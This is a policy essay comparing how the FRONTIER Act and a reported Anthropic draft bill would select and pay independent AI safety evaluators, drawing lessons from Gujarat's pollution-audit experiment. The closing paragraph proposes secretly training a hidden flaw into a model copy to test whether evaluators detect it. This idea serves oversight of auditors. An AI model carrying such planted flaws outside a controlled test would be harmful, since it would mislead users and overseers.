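Under the bill, a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the results. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards against catastrophic risks were adequate.

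The table compares the terms for these licensed verifiers with those in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old terms | Gujarat, new terms | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Access | Three visits a year | Three visits a year | Whatever the assessment reasonably requires |
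| Who gets the full report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer and the government |
| Who decides on rehiring | The plant, within limits | Researchers, at random | The developer |

The bill is strongest on access and publication. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not remove a finding before the government saw it. The developer could redact the public version for reasons such as trade secrets or security, but it would have to describe and justify the redactions, and officials could ask for a review. The verifier would also have to report any significant limits on its access.

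The bill does less about selection and rehiring. It explicitly bans linking fees to results for the yearly auditors, but the Commerce Department would write the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers later. A license alone offers little reassurance, since Gujarat's auditors also needed certification and could lose it. But the regulator there seldom did more than a formal review of the audits, so a more active regulator might get better results.

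Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that licensed verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and that the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work failed in practice. The bill lets a verifier keep its license if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems if someone would discover the ones they leave out. But the bill sets the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53, and incidents that serious are rare. A careless verifier with a 2% chance each year of an incident exposing its work would last 50 years on average before that happened. In Gujarat, where a fifth of readings were rechecked, an auditor who took ten readings had an 89% chance of at least one recheck.

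The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Doing this often, at random and with a different verifier would come close to Gujarat's rechecks, but the bill leaves the decision to officials. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit willful misconduct. That might persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it would give them less reason to be careful.

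A verifier could subcontract part of an assessment but would remain responsible for it. The subcontractor would have to meet the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The bill does not mention piece rates or time limits, so an independent verifier could still rely on raters who had three minutes per answer.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's terms for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. Labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing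 the assessment.

The draft has no licensing requirement. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Gujarat's old system is good evidence for his concern, since competition there drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. The objection also applies, less strongly, to the FRONTIER Act. Its licensing standards would set a minimum, but developers could still choose the least demanding verifier that met it.

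One argument for keeping the government's role small is that officials who can grant and revoke licenses could favor evaluators they like or shut out ones whose findings embarrass them. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch targeted the company. But the risk of such abuse is a better argument for published licensing criteria and appeals to a court than for self-certification, which would leave nobody able to exclude a careless evaluator.

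After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws. Its head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections, Hashim reports.

### Pooled funds and random assignment

Neither licensing nor registration would stop a lab from seeking out a lenient evaluator. Under a closer copy of the Gujarat experiment, labs would pay a levy into a common fund, and qualified evaluators would be assigned at random and paid a fixed fee. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so Congress could fund evaluations in a similar way. However, the Gujarat experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

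Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI labs than for factories. Few organizations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and choosing randomly between two of them would not add much independence. An evaluator also needs time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues recognize this problem in financial auditing and suggest assignments of more than a year. Labs would also object to giving an unreleased model to an evaluator whose security they did not trust. The people who ran the fund would have considerable power over which evaluators stayed in business.

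A lab could instead keep its chosen evaluator while the fund paid a second one, drawn at random, to repeat a fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the model. This would cost much less than replacing every evaluator and would catch results the first evaluator had misreported, but not failures it had never looked for.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract, proposed by Rahman, that could help with those failures. Under it, an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A lab could train a hidden flaw into a copy of its model, tell only the fund's managers, and give the copy to several evaluators. The managers could see who found the flaw and whether evaluators chosen by the lab missed it more often than those assigned at random. As with gold questions, the managers would have to vary the flaws so that evaluators did not learn to recognize them.
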